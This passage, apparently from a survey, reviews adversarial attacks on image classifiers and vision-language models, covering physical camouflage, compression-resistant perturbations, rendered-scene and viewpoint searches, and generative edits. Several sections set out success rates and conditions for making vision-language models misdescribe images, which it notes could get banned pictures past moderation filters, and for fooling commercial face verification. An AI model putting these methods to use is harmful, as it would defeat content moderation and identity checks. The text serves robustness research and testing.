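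### Patterns in front of a camera

An attacker who can't edit the image file needs a pattern that still works when photographed. Early experiments showed that this is possible, including the one in which a phone app labeled a printed photo of a washer as a safe. In 2017 Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labeled as a rifle from most angles. They computed the pattern on its surface to work across many simulated views, a technique that NIST describes as a way to withstand changes in angle and viewpoint. Other researchers used printed glasses frames and stickers on stop signs.

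The stickers and frames needed more than faint noise to work, and they were easy to see. Gilmer and colleagues note that it is hard to make subtle alterations that still work when the light, perspective or image size changes. The attackers also had to plan for the views the camera might capture.

Visible patterns continued to attract attention in 2026, mostly as demonstrations. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) reports watching the artist Simon Weckert try out such a shirt. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) describes clothing and car wraps by the security researcher Bill Swearingen that can hinder some surveillance software. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that black-and-white stripes can make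 a vehicle or robot misjudge the distance to an obstacle. This finding concerns depth perception rather than classification, and it comes from research, not a recorded crash.

Chapple reports in *Zebra Trucks* that Russian forces in the war in Ukraine have painted military vehicles in bold patterns, much like the dazzle camouflage of the First World War, which could help hide them from Ukrainian drones. It is uncertain how well this works. AI experts expect any vivid pattern to work only briefly, presumably because developers can add pictures of painted trucks to the training data. If the paint does fool a drone, it is because the drone's software has not learned to recognize trucks with that appearance. The pattern is also visible to soldiers.

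### Files that never pass through a camera

Small perturbations are most worth taking seriously in uploaded files, because the attacker sets every pixel value directly and no lens, lighting or viewing angle can disrupt the perturbation.

Platforms often compress uploaded pictures, which can remove fine patterns. *How stealthy is stealthy?* tested four attacks that make a classifier mistake cats for dogs, with changes of up to about 25 of the 255 steps. After ordinary JPEG compression, only 1 to 19 percent of the images, depending on the attack, kept nearly all of their effect. But when the researchers used an attack they had designed to resist compression, the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by less than 0.3 for 89 percent of the images. Compression can therefore hinder attackers who don't plan for it, but it isn't a reliable defence.

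Researchers have also recently extended these attacks to vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in ordinary text and which some companies use to moderate content. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) tried to make an openly available model, Qwen3-VL, describe one picture as if it were another. They counted a complete success only if the model named the false object, confirmed that it was there, and denied that the real one was. They succeeded on 38.2 percent of 469 pairs of pictures with changes of at most 4 steps per pixel value, and on 64.4 percent with changes of at most 8. Many of the failures were partial successes, and at 4 steps the model confirmed the presence of the false object in 80.6 percent of cases. Even complete successes could mix the two pictures, as when the model described a tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone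 steps where the original photograph showed a dog.

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four open models with changes of up to about 13 steps. At least 93 percent of the altered images got a description that no longer matched the original one. Getting a model to give a description the attacker had chosen was much harder, with success rates from 2 to 41 percent. But any harmless description might be enough to get a banned picture past a filter.

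Both were laboratory experiments in which automated judges scored the answers. The attackers had access to the internal workings of the models, or at least of the part that processes images. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether their images would fool other models or survive compression and resizing. They write that their figures do not measure the cost of a deployable attack. Zini and colleagues leave transfer between models to future work.

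Zhang and colleagues make a reasonable case that access is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Developers now publish many capable models, and a company that builds its service on one of them exposes the part an attacker needs. Without this access, attackers can sometimes succeed by computing the perturbation on a public model and hoping that it also works on the target. They cite several papers that use this method, usually with changes of 8 to 16 steps. One of these papers, from 2025, reports in its title a success rate above 90 percent against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Newer models have since surpassed these three.

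The 2018 argument about the effort these attacks require has also weakened. Zini and colleagues needed about 100 seconds on a single high-end graphics processor to compute an adversarial image against one of their models. An attacker would still need some expertise, but could reuse the image many times, as the advertisers on Tieba did with a single picture.

Those advertisers would also have had a motive to use faint perturbations, which would have left their pictures intact, whereas every sticker, blur or rotation makes a picture less attractive to customers. Gilmer and colleagues are right that this is not an example of attackers needing an indistinguishable change, but attackers can prefer a method without needing it. Computed noise may have been absent from the 2018 collection more because it was expensive and advertisers didn't know how to make it than because they had no use for it.

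The search of the incident database dates from before 2023, and the Chinese images are even older, so neither can rule out that attackers have since changed their methods. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, but cites the earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for this. The 2026 experiments show that small perturbations can work against current kinds of models, but not that criminals use them. The risk is greatest for a service that runs a published model on files exactly as users upload them, because an attacker then has the same conditions as in the laboratory.

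## How can a 3D renderer find scenes that a classifier gets wrong?

A scene-level edit works through any camera, so nobody needs to control the image file. But finding a harmful edit in the real world is slow, because someone has to move the object, adjust the lighting and take a new photograph for every attempt. A computer with a 3D renderer can make thousands of attempts unattended.

The renderer takes the place of R in the formula x = R(s), and a search over the scene parameters in s repeats four steps:

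1. Choose values for these parameters, within limits that keep the object recognizable.
2. Render the picture.
3. Run the classifier and record how strongly it favours the correct label.
4. Choose new values that should weaken the correct label, and render again.

The search ends when the classifier's top prediction is wrong. Nobody has to label the rendered images, because whoever loaded a 3D model of a mug knows that they show a mug. Search methods differ mainly in how they choose new values for the scene parameters.

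### A search with two parameters

Suppose we can vary the camera's angle above a table, θ, from 0 to 80 degrees, and the light level, ℓ, from 0.2 to 1. (Below 0.2, people could no longer see the mug.) The margin m is the classifier's score for "mug" minus its highest score for any other label, so a negative margin means an error. Real classifiers have no simple formula for this, but let us say that here

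m = 1 + 2ℓ − 4a², where a = θ/80.

Using a instead of θ puts the angle on a scale similar to that of the light. We start at 20 degrees and a light level of 0.8, where the margin is 2.35. The search has no access to the formula, so it renders the mug from slightly higher and slightly lower, then with slightly more and slightly less light, and compares the margins within each pair. These four renders give a slope of −2 for a and +2 for ℓ, so raising the camera and dimming the light both lower the margin. Moving each parameter by 0.05 times its slope, in the direction that lowers the margin, and repeating the process gives the following path.

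| Step | Angle | Light | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20° | 0.8 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 28° | 0.7 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 39° | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 55° | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 77° | 0.4 | −1.89 |

The search took about 20 renders and went past the point where the classifier first fails. With the light at 0.4, the classifier already fails at 54 degrees, while at the original light level it would not fail until 65 degrees.

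Random guessing would have been faster than following the slope. About 26 percent of the allowed settings produce an error, so a random search would find one after about four renders on average. Following the slope helps when errors are rare or when the search has to produce a particular wrong label. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical as parameters are added, because testing ten values of each takes 100 renders for two parameters but a million for six.

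### Gradients through the renderer

Measuring slopes by trial, the method of finite differences, costs two renders per parameter at every step. A differentiable renderer can calculate all the slopes together, using the chain rule:

∂m/∂s = (∂m/∂x) × (∂x/∂s).

The fast gradient sign method uses the first factor, the effect of each pixel value on the classifier. The second factor is the effect of each scene parameter on the pixel values, which ordinary renderers don't supply. They build objects out of small triangles, and a triangle either covers a pixel or doesn't, so the pixel's colour jumps when a triangle's edge crosses it. Differentiable renderers make this change gradual.

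Using gradients from a differentiable renderer doesn't always make the search better. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tried to make a classifier give each of the 50 most common wrong labels for an object. Finite differences succeeded in a median of 92 percent of attempts, random search in 78 percent, and the differentiable renderer's gradients in 32 percent. The last figure isn't directly comparable because that renderer had somewhat different lighting and lower picture quality, but its gradients were also noisy.

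### Small changes and strange poses

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, were among the first to search this way. They trained two networks, AlexNet and ResNet-34, to recognize 55 categories of object from ShapeNet, a public collection of 3D models. They then looked for unnoticeable changes to the scene that would cause an error, and limited the change in any pixel value to 18 on a scale of 0 to 255.

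| What the search could change | Success against AlexNet | Success against ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values directly | 100% | 99.6% |
| Direction of the surface at each point | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Lighting | 29.6% | 14.2% |
| Material | 18.9% | 3.4% |
| Surface, lighting and material together | 94.4% | 94.9% |

The search had a high success rate when it changed surface direction, but the resulting surfaces need not match any solid object. It could change two angles at every point of the picture, which gave it almost as much freedom as an attack on pixels. The search usually failed when it changed lighting or material, which are closer to what someone could change in a room. Zeng and colleagues also tried and failed to reproduce computed pixel perturbations by changing the scene, which supports the view that such perturbations hardly ever match a change in the scene.

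Alcorn and colleagues used a 3D renderer to search for scenes that a classifier gets wrong, without requiring that the change be invisible. They bought about a hundred 3D models and kept the 30 best, from ImageNet classes relevant to traffic, such as school buses, street signs and park benches. On ordinary views, the classifier Inception-v3 got 83 percent of the renders right, compared with 77 percent of ImageNet photographs. The researchers then rotated each object randomly around all three axes and varied its position in the frame and distance from the camera. For the median object, the classifier got only 3.09 percent of these renders right.

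The paper's claim that classifiers get 97 percent of an object's poses wrong comes from a sample in which a bus was as likely to be on its roof as on its wheels, so the figure is not a good estimate of the error rate in use. Many of the objects were also far from the camera, and most of the correct answers were for objects near it. The paper calls classifying an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task, and people might not recognize some of the views either.

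Another of their tests is more relevant to ordinary use because it starts from poses the classifier got right. They took 100 such poses per object and changed one parameter at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The smallest change that caused an error was typically a rotation of 8 to 10 degrees, a shift of 2 pixels sideways or 4.5 pixels vertically, or a 5.4 percent change in the area the object took up. A finer search might have found smaller changes that cause errors.

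The poses also fooled other networks. AlexNet misclassified 99.9 percent of the poses that Inception-v3 had most confidently misclassified, but it also misclassified 99.67 percent of random poses of these objects, so its result is weak evidence that the errors transfer. The results for YOLOv3, a program that locates and labels objects, are better evidence. It failed on 75.5 percent of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3, but on only 19 percent of those that Inception-v3 had confidently classified correctly.

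To compare the renders with reality, the researchers collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 got wrong and rebuilt the poses with their 3D models. When the photograph showed an unusual pose, the classifier also got 98.3 percent of the renders wrong, but it would have got about 97 percent of random poses wrong. When the photograph looked like an ordinary ImageNet picture, the classifier got about 45 percent of the renders right, so some of the 3D objects were easier to recognize than the real ones. In a separate set of 56 photographs with matching renders, the classifier gave the same top answer for the photograph and its render 71 percent of the time. As a more direct test, the researchers filmed a real phone, pair of jeans, street sign and umbrella, and found frames from odd angles that the classifier got wrong.

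### 3DB and the contents of a mug

Each of these studies needed its own tools, but *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) introduced general software for such tests. A user loads the classifier, 3D models and surroundings, then chooses which properties to vary and how to search them, such as by trying every point on a grid. The program renders the scenes, records every prediction, and displays the results by object and by property.

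3DB calls the adjustable properties controls. The software comes with more than ten, and users can write their own. Some change the scene before rendering, including the object's position and orientation, the camera, the zoom, the texture, the time of day, and objects that block the view. Others change the rendered image, for example by adding noise or blur. The default renderer is Blender, a free 3D program that produces high-quality images but no gradients. The researchers therefore mostly measured average accuracy across many scenes instead of searching for the worst one. Each scene with complex surroundings took 15 seconds to render, so the researchers spread the work over many machines.

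They tested ResNet-18, which gets 69.8 percent of ImageNet's validation pictures right, on objects from 16 classes. Several results confirmed earlier findings in more realistic pictures:

- Background: Average accuracy was five times lower on a grey pier than in a factory yard. When the researchers placed a mug in 408 different surroundings, the classifier did best with skies, fields and mountains and worst indoors and in cities. This is the opposite of what one would expect if it relied on familiar surroundings. The best backgrounds were plain, and accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose.
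- Texture: The researchers covered household objects in the skins of seven animals, including zebras and crocodiles. On pictures that the classifier had got right before, accuracy fell by 90 to 95 percent, and the new answers mostly matched the skin. One exception was a pitcher, which it usually called a vase.
- Orientation: Turning a drill had a large effect on accuracy, while turning a tennis ball had little.

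The effect of one control can depend on another. The classifier usually recognized an orange at twice its normal size, but it got the orange wrong in one sunlit mountain landscape. Tests that varied only the size or only the background would have missed this failure.

The mug also shows how a user can follow up a result. 3DB can trace each pixel back to a point on the object's surface, which let the researchers calculate accuracy separately for pictures in which a given part was visible. Accuracy dropped when the inside of the mug could be seen. They noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, and wrote a control that filled the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. At 79 percent of the viewpoints, changing the liquid changed the answer for at least one mixture. Coffee made "coffee mug" most likely, water moved the answers towards "bucket", and milk moved them towards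 "cup" or "pill bottle". ("Cup" is hardly a serious mistake.)

However, the classifier recognized this mug poorly to begin with. Even in an easy pose on a white background, it identified the mug in only 13.4 percent of renders, compared with 42 percent of ImageNet's photographs of mugs. An object this close to the decision boundary will change labels easily. The liquid clearly affected the answer for this mug, but it might have a much smaller effect on a mug that the classifier recognizes well.

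Leclerc and colleagues also rebuilt rendered scenes with physical objects. They obtained a detailed 3D model of a studio room and models of objects they owned, some of which they scanned themselves. For each object, they chose five renders that ResNet-18 got right and five that it got wrong. To match each render, they positioned the real object in the room using a phone app that laid the render over the camera's view, then took a photograph.

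The classifier was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both in 85 percent of cases. If it had classified every photograph correctly, the results would have matched in only 50 percent of cases, so the renders did predict which scenes would cause errors. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill, whose reflections are hard to reproduce. Two errors counted as a match even if the wrong labels differed. The test used a single, carefully modelled room, so it doesn't measure how often errors recur in less controlled places.

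### Viewpoints that fool a classifier on real objects

Buying or building a 3D model for every object is a lot of work. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a neural radiance field on photographs of the object from about 100 views. This small network takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To render a new view, a program follows a line from the camera through each pixel and adds up the colours along it.

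The search varied three camera angles and three coordinates. A single failing viewpoint would be of little use, because nobody can hold a phone at exactly the computed position, and small flaws in the reconstruction might be causing the error. The researchers therefore searched for a whole region of failing viewpoints, described by a probability distribution p over viewpoints v. They maximized

average loss over p + λH(p),

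where the loss is high when the classifier is wrong, H(p) is the entropy, which grows as the distribution spreads out, and λ sets how much the spread counts. Calculating gradients through the renderer would have taken over 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. Instead, the program drew 50 viewpoints from p, moved p towards those with high losses, and repeated this 100 times, for a total of 5,000 renders per object.

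The researchers first tested 100 computer-made objects. ResNet-50 was wrong on 54 percent of random viewpoints, 89 percent of viewpoints drawn from the final distributions, and 98 percent of the viewpoints at their centres. At those central viewpoints, it was still wrong for 91 percent when the researchers replaced the reconstruction with the original 3D model, so reconstruction flaws caused some of the errors. In one example, the classifier called a reconstructed street sign a spatula but recognized the original from the same viewpoint. The paper calls the pictures of the original models "real", but the objects were computer models.

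The entropy term widened the regions. The typical spread in the horizontal angle rose from under 5 degrees to about 22, and the success rate at the centre also rose slightly.

The researchers then tested the method on eight physical objects. They photographed each with a phone, computed a viewpoint meant to fool the classifier, filmed the object from around that position, and ran ResNet-50 on 100 frames of the video. ResNet-50 misclassified every frame for the school bus, the keyboard, the shoe and one of two warplanes, 99 percent for the French loaf, 95 percent for the pineapple, and 81 percent for the other warplane. It misclassified none for the orange, presumably because an orange looks much the same from every side. The frames for each object come from one video and resemble each other, so this is closer to eight tests than to 800. The objects also sat on white paper, which made the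 scenes simpler than most. In a further test without the paper, the method found failing viewpoints for a chair, a keyboard, a street sign and a traffic light, which the classifier took for a canoe.

The researchers also used the viewpoints that caused errors to build ImageNet-V, a test set of 10,000 images, and ran 40 classifiers on it. Most got 70 to 80 percent right from ordinary viewpoints, but none reached 50 percent on ImageNet-V. Because the viewpoints were selected to fool ResNet-50, the results show how much they also lower other networks' accuracy, not how often such viewpoints occur.

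*Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that the earlier search method is slow and that its single bell-shaped distribution can't describe several separate regions of failure. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, used a mixture of several distributions instead. In *LychSim* (2026), a simulator moves the camera around an object to find the view where SAM, a model that outlines objects, does worst. This search found failures even with common objects in simple surroundings.

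### Errors inside the training distribution

A classifier trained on photographs may fail on a render because its training data included few examples of that pose, or no renders. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, ruled out both explanations by training networks on about half a million renders. They used ShapeNet objects from 11 categories and drew the camera and light settings at random from fixed ranges. The camera had ten parameters, and each of up to four lights had eleven. Any new render with settings in these ranges therefore belonged to the training distribution.

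The search starts from a picture the network classifies correctly and uses CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that needs no gradients. The program tries a batch of nearby settings, keeps those that worsen the network's predictions most, shifts and reshapes the region it samples from to match them, and repeats.

ResNet-18 misclassified 71 percent of the starting pictures when only the camera was changed, by an average of 1.83 percent of its range. It failed on 42 percent when only the lights were changed, by an average of 6.52 percent. Three transformers, a newer kind of network, failed more often, on 85 or 86 percent of pictures with camera changes and 51 to 65 percent with light changes. Two networks designed to tolerate sideways shifts of the picture still failed on 45 and 53 percent when the camera moved.

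ResNet-18 got only 75 percent of random test pictures right, so errors were expected. The new result is that the errors lie close to correct answers. They were also scattered across the whole range of camera positions, with no clear pattern that a developer could fix by adding, for example, more views from above.

Madan and colleagues think the errors occur because, when scenes have many parameters, most pictures lie close to the true boundary between two classes. Their evidence comes mainly from a simpler task without images, in which networks separated points from two boxes. Networks with over 99 percent accuracy still had an error near every correctly classified test point unless the training set was very large. With 500 dimensions, even 10 million training points weren't enough to prevent this. The explanation is harder to test on rendered pictures because nobody knows exactly where the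 true boundary is.

A scene inside the training distribution can also be unlikely in deployment. The objects all had the same plain material, the lights could be any colour, and the camera could be upside down. The result shows that training on a parameter's full range doesn't remove the errors within that range.

### Designed experiments

Once a search has found errors, a developer still needs to know what to fix. The training pictures may never have shown the object from above, or they may have shown it from above but always on a wooden table, so that the classifier now depends on the wood. In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) calls the first problem a Type I gap (missing coverage) and the second a Type II gap (false dependence), and proposes finding both with the statistics of designed experiments.

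The idea is to vary several factors together according to a plan. With two settings each for angle, light and background, there are eight combinations, but four can be enough:

| Render | Angle | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Dim | Cluttered |
| 2 | High | Dim | Plain |
| 3 | Low | Bright | Plain |
| 4 | High | Bright | Cluttered |

Each setting appears twice, and each pair of settings once. To estimate the effect of the background, we compare the classifier's average loss on renders 1 and 4 with that on renders 2 and 3. Because we leave out half of the combinations, this estimate can be wrong. If the classifier has trouble only when a high angle and dim light coincide, the loss on render 2 goes up, and part of the increase will look like an effect of the background. Sarkar's example, eight images for five factors, has the same weakness, and the orange in the mountains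 shows that such interactions happen.

For each factor, the method then calculates an F statistic, which is the variation in loss between the factor's settings divided by the variation within each setting. A high F means that the loss depends on the factor, but it doesn't explain why. To tell the two kinds of gap apart, the method also checks whether performance drops at settings that were rare or absent in training. If it does, the factor has a coverage gap. If performance doesn't drop there, but a factor that should be irrelevant still has a significant F, the classifier has a false dependence.

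Sarkar tested this by introducing known faults. In one test, a network learned to name simple shapes from 30,000 pictures in which each shape always appeared at certain horizontal positions, and only a few of the 40 possible orientations occurred. The method found both faults, with an F of 45.9 for orientation and 2.1 for horizontal position. But size (5.8) and vertical position (1.5) were also significant, so under the stated rule they should have counted as false dependences too. The results table lists no gap for either. Small shapes may be harder to tell apart, and there is no way to distinguish that from a shortcut with this kind of test.

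In another test, a network trained on scenes that varied only in material had to outline objects in artificial scenes. The method identified background clutter as the main false dependence (F = 89.8) and partly hidden objects as the missing coverage. The last test used a faulty image generator that also changed an object's size when it changed the drawing style. The F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1. Such a rise could help people notice when an image generator changes more than they asked for.

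Training on new images aimed at the diagnosed faults raised accuracy on the shapes from 49.9 to 79.0 percent. The same number of randomly varied images raised it to at least 82.4 percent, so the diagnosis is useful for explaining the faults rather than for producing better training data. The promise that a diagnosis would need only a few images also remains untested, because the two main diagnoses used 5,000 and 400. All the images were simple computer graphics.

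### Exact control and imperfect models

The main advantage of a renderer is that it can change one property of a scene and keep everything else fixed, as in a controlled experiment. Photographs of mugs of milk and mugs of coffee also differ in shape, lighting and surroundings. When 3DB changes only the liquid, any change in the classifier's prediction must be due to the liquid.

The known label is less of an advantage than it seems, because it guarantees that the object is in the scene but not that anyone could recognize it in the picture. Dong and colleagues dealt with this by limiting the camera's range. A very wide range, as in the study of random poses, produces many errors but includes pictures that people might also get wrong.

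A bad 3D model can also make a classifier look worse than it is. Scanners tend to record reflections as part of an object's colour, and Leclerc and colleagues had to correct their models' materials by hand. For *MAPS* (2026), a set of rendered test images, researchers used CMA-ES, with up to ten restarts, to search for settings of nine scene parameters at which a classifier recognizes each object, rather than settings at which it fails. This identifies 3D models that the classifier never recognizes during the search, but it wouldn't have flagged the 3DB mug, which the classifier did recognize occasionally.

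Rebuilding the scene with real objects is a stronger check, and researchers are beginning to include it from the start. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) searches rendered car interiors for scenes that a model describes wrongly, then compares the failures with reconstructed real scenes. It also measures how much the failures differ from each other, because a search can easily return many near-copies of one scene, such as the same piece of luggage turned by a few degrees.

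3D models are expensive, so all this work uses small collections, such as the 16 classes in the 3DB tests or the 100 objects used to make ImageNet-V, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. A search also can't find errors caused by details missing from the scene description, such as a scratch, a wet surface or a hand holding the mug. Editing a photograph with an image generator can add these details without a 3D model, but unlike rendering, it doesn't guarantee that everything else stays the same.

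## How can a photograph be edited until the classifier fails?

Unlike a rendered image, a photograph has no scene description, so an editing program has to start from the finished picture. The edited photograph is x′ = G(x, a), where x is the original, G is an image generator trained to make edits, and a specifies the edit, such as a hair colour or a sentence describing a new background. An attacker varies a until the classifier gets x′ wrong.

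What we can learn from the error depends largely on how many numbers *a* contains. If *a* is a single number that runs from black hair to blond, the search can do little more than change the hair. If *a* contains hundreds of thousands, the search can also add fine patterns unrelated to hair.

### Colour and texture

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) used an existing network that colours black-and-white photographs. The network takes the brightness of every pixel and a few hints, each giving the colour at one point, and fills in the remaining colours. The researchers kept the brightness and the network fixed and varied the colours and positions of the hints until a classifier gave a wrong label they had chosen in advance. They started with 50 hints that had the photograph's real colours, placed where the network's colour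 predictions were most certain, so that a road would stay grey but an umbrella could change colour.

When the search could alter the colouring network itself, roads no longer stayed grey. In a picture of a car meant to be classified as a "tench" (a fish), the road turned blue, and pictures aimed at "golf cart" took on a green tint. These pictures don't look like real photographs, but they suggest which colours the classifier associates with a class.

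To change texture, the researchers found a picture of the target class that already resembled the photograph. They then adjusted the photograph's pixels to bring its texture statistics closer to that picture's, with a small extra reward for the wrong label. Nothing was held strictly fixed, and the main limit was a maximum of 42 small steps.

Both methods produced the chosen label in at least 98 percent of attempts on three networks. Online workers also saw an original and an altered picture for three seconds and chose which was real. They picked the altered one 47.6 percent of the time for the most restricted colour edits and 43.3 percent for the standard texture edits, where 50 percent would mean they couldn't tell. Loosening the limits on the colour edits made the attack stronger but easier to spot. The share of images that still fooled the classifier after JPEG compression rose from 38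 to 52 percent, while the share of trials in which workers picked the altered picture fell to 42.7 percent.

The 98 percent failure rate is for edited photographs and may not hold for objects that have really been repainted. The colour edits created smooth patches in which the colour changed but the brightness didn't. In most photographs the two change together, at the edges of objects, and Bhattad and colleagues suspect that the attack works partly because the classifiers had never seen such patches. A repainted car would not have them. The texture method sets pixel values directly, so its results are closer to large pixel-level perturbations than to objects with a new surface.

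### Facial attributes

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, gave the search much less freedom. They used Fader Networks, generators that rebuild a portrait while a slider controls an attribute such as age or eyeglasses. The search followed the classifier's gradients and moved only the sliders, which in principle left the rest of the face unchanged. The target network classified portraits as male or female, with 99.7 percent accuracy on unedited ones. On 500 portraits, its accuracy fell to 52 percent when the search controlled the eyeglasses, 35 percent for age, and 14 percent for the shape of the nose. With three attributes at once, it fell to between 1 and 3 percent.

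As a comparison, the researchers tried ten random slider settings on each portrait and kept the most harmful. For single attributes, accuracy stayed between 89 and 96 percent, so passing a portrait through the generator rarely caused an error by itself. (The search didn't always help. With a different generator and five attributes, random settings lowered accuracy to 33 percent and the search only to 70 percent.)

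An edit made with a slider is unlikely to contain a hidden, computed noise pattern, which makes these errors more interesting than the ones from the texture attack. But the paper reports no test of whether people would still give the edited portraits their original label. People use age and nose shape, among other things, to judge whether a face is male or female, and pushing a slider too far can produce a face that nobody could classify. Some of the published examples are severely distorted. Fazlija and colleagues list this paper among several on unrestricted attacks that did not evaluate image quality.

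Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, compared a small search with a large one. They attacked face verification, which decides whether two portraits show the same person, and tried to get one person's portrait accepted as a specific other person's. Their generator could edit 17 attributes, mostly expressions and hair colours. They first made an ordinary edit, such as turning black hair blond, and then searched for a mixture of the original and edited versions that would fool the system.

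The small search used a single number to set the mixture, such as halfway between black and blond hair. It fooled the main network for only one face out of 1,280 (0.08 percent), even though a face counted as a success if any of the 17 attributes worked. The large search mixed the two versions inside the generator, with a separate weight for every value in one of its internal layers and a penalty for abrupt differences between neighbouring weights. This raised the success rate to 100 percent.

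The 0.08 percent shows that the named attribute contributed very little to the attack's success, and that nearly all of it came from the extra freedom. It does not show that face verification copes well with dyed hair, because making a face pass for one particular stranger is much harder than keeping it from being recognized. Another experiment in the same paper, on street scenes, shows how large the extra freedom can be. The internal layer had 16 × 16 × 1,024 = 262,144 values, while the picture itself had only 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608. In one example, the researchers inserted a car beside a pedestrian, and a network that labels every part of the street no longer marked the pedestrian. A real car parked in the same place might not have that effect.

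The method works well as an attack. Qiu and colleagues tested their portraits on Face++, a commercial verification service they had not used in the search, and fooled it in 67.7 percent of cases, compared with 56.1 percent for the best pixel-level method. On a similar service from AliYun, the figures were 36.5 and 30 percent.

### One object at a time

Instead of limiting the search to a few sliders, Shetty, Fritz and Schiele, in *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation*, limited it to appearances that real objects have. They edited single objects in photographs of everyday scenes, and their target was YOLOv3, so a failure could be a missed object as well as a wrong label. They kept the object's pose, using a map of its parts, and left its surroundings alone. Only the appearance could change, and for each part it had to be a mixture

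α₁V₁ + α₂V₂ + … + αₙVₙ,

where V₁ to Vₙ are numerical codes for the same part in n real objects of the same class, and the weights α are positive and add up to 1. A cow could get its head colour from one cow and its flank from another, but no part could go beyond the range of the examples. Without this limit, the search often ended in unrealistic images.

Ten steps of gradient descent lowered YOLOv3's mean average precision on 37,000 images from 81.2 to 62.4. This score, out of 100, falls when the detector misses objects or makes false detections. When the search could also move and resize the object, the score fell to 59.5. In one example, a bird gradually acquired a brown head and a yellow circle on its body, and the detector reported a dog and a frisbee. In another, a dog among sheep turned white, and the detector labeled it a sheep.

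Three people judged each of 250 edited objects and 250 real ones. The majority accepted the label for 93 percent of the edited objects and 99 percent of the real ones. They also rated how typical each object looked. Most edited objects scored between 2 and 3 out of 5, while most real ones scored 4 or 5. YOLOv3 also did worse on less typical real objects, getting 35 to 40 percent of them right, compared with over 70 percent of the most typical. This is some evidence that the edited objects' unusual appearance caused part of the drop.

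Shetty and colleagues compare the edited images with untouched photographs, so it is unclear how much of the drop in the detector's performance comes from the search and how much from the editing itself. To edit an object, their program cut it out, filled the hole, and pasted in a synthetic version made at a resolution of 128 by 128 pixels. Each of these steps could have harmed the detector's performance before the search began. The paper also reports that the detector lost confidence in about 59 percent of the other objects in the picture, which the program had not edited. About half of them would lose some confidence even if small disturbances moved it up or down at random.

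### Editing a photograph through its caption

All these methods need a generator that somebody has trained for particular attributes or objects. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step, can follow a written description instead, so a tester can ask for almost any change in words. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, built an automatic test on this. One of their examples starts from an ImageNet photograph of huskies pulling a sled, which ResNet-50 correctly labels "dog sled". The program processes it in six steps:

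1. A captioning network describes the photograph in at least 20 words.
2. A language model changes one element of the caption. This can be the subject, another object, an adjective, the background (including the weather), or the type of image, such as a painting instead of a photo. Here it replaces the huskies with schnauzers. The researchers had trained the model on about 600 example edits written by GPT-3.5.
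3. The program discards the new caption if the changed words are too close in meaning to the correct label or to the words they replace.
4. The program runs the diffusion model backwards to find the noise from which it would produce this photograph. Small errors build up on the way, so the program also adjusts an extra input at every step until the original comes back accurately.
5. The diffusion model starts from the same noise and makes the picture again with the new caption. For part of the process, it reuses its record of how the regions of the original relate to each other, which helps to keep the sled and the snow where they were. Reusing the record for longer preserves more but prevents large changes, such as new weather, so the program tries six settings.
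6. The program checks whether the picture has changed in the way the caption has.

The last check relies on CLIP, a network that turns both pictures and captions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a caption that match. If ΔI is the difference between the lists for the new and old pictures, and ΔT the difference between those for the captions, the program compares their directions with

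(ΔI · ΔT) / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖).

This value is 1 if the picture changed in exactly the same direction as the caption and 0 if the two changes are unrelated. The program also discards any picture that still fits the old caption better than the new one.

ResNet-50 no longer recognized a dog sled after Prabhu and colleagues changed the huskies pulling it to schnauzers. They suggest this is because few schnauzers pulled sleds in the training photographs. That may be right, but the classifier's confidence also dropped a lot when they changed the huskies to other popular sled dogs, which it should have seen more often. The classifier may depend on huskies in particular, or the generated dogs may differ from real ones in some way besides breed.

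### What LANCE measured

The full test used 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers were already known to rely on the surroundings, so it was likely to find more errors than a test on randomly chosen classes. Each class has 50 test photographs, and the program produced 781 edited images that passed all the checks. For comparison, the researchers made one set by regenerating the photographs with unchanged captions and another by replacing a random word in each caption.

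| Test set | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.86% | 85.42% | 85.42% | 56.25% |
| Regenerated, same caption | 79.86% | 85.42% | 85.24% | 55.90% |
| Random word replaced | 78.81% | 81.91% | 85.79% | 50.13% |
| One element edited (LANCE) | 74.01% | 79.00% | 81.18% | 48.27% |

ViT-B and ConvNeXt are newer networks than ResNet-50. CLIP can also act as a classifier by picking the label whose text best matches the picture.

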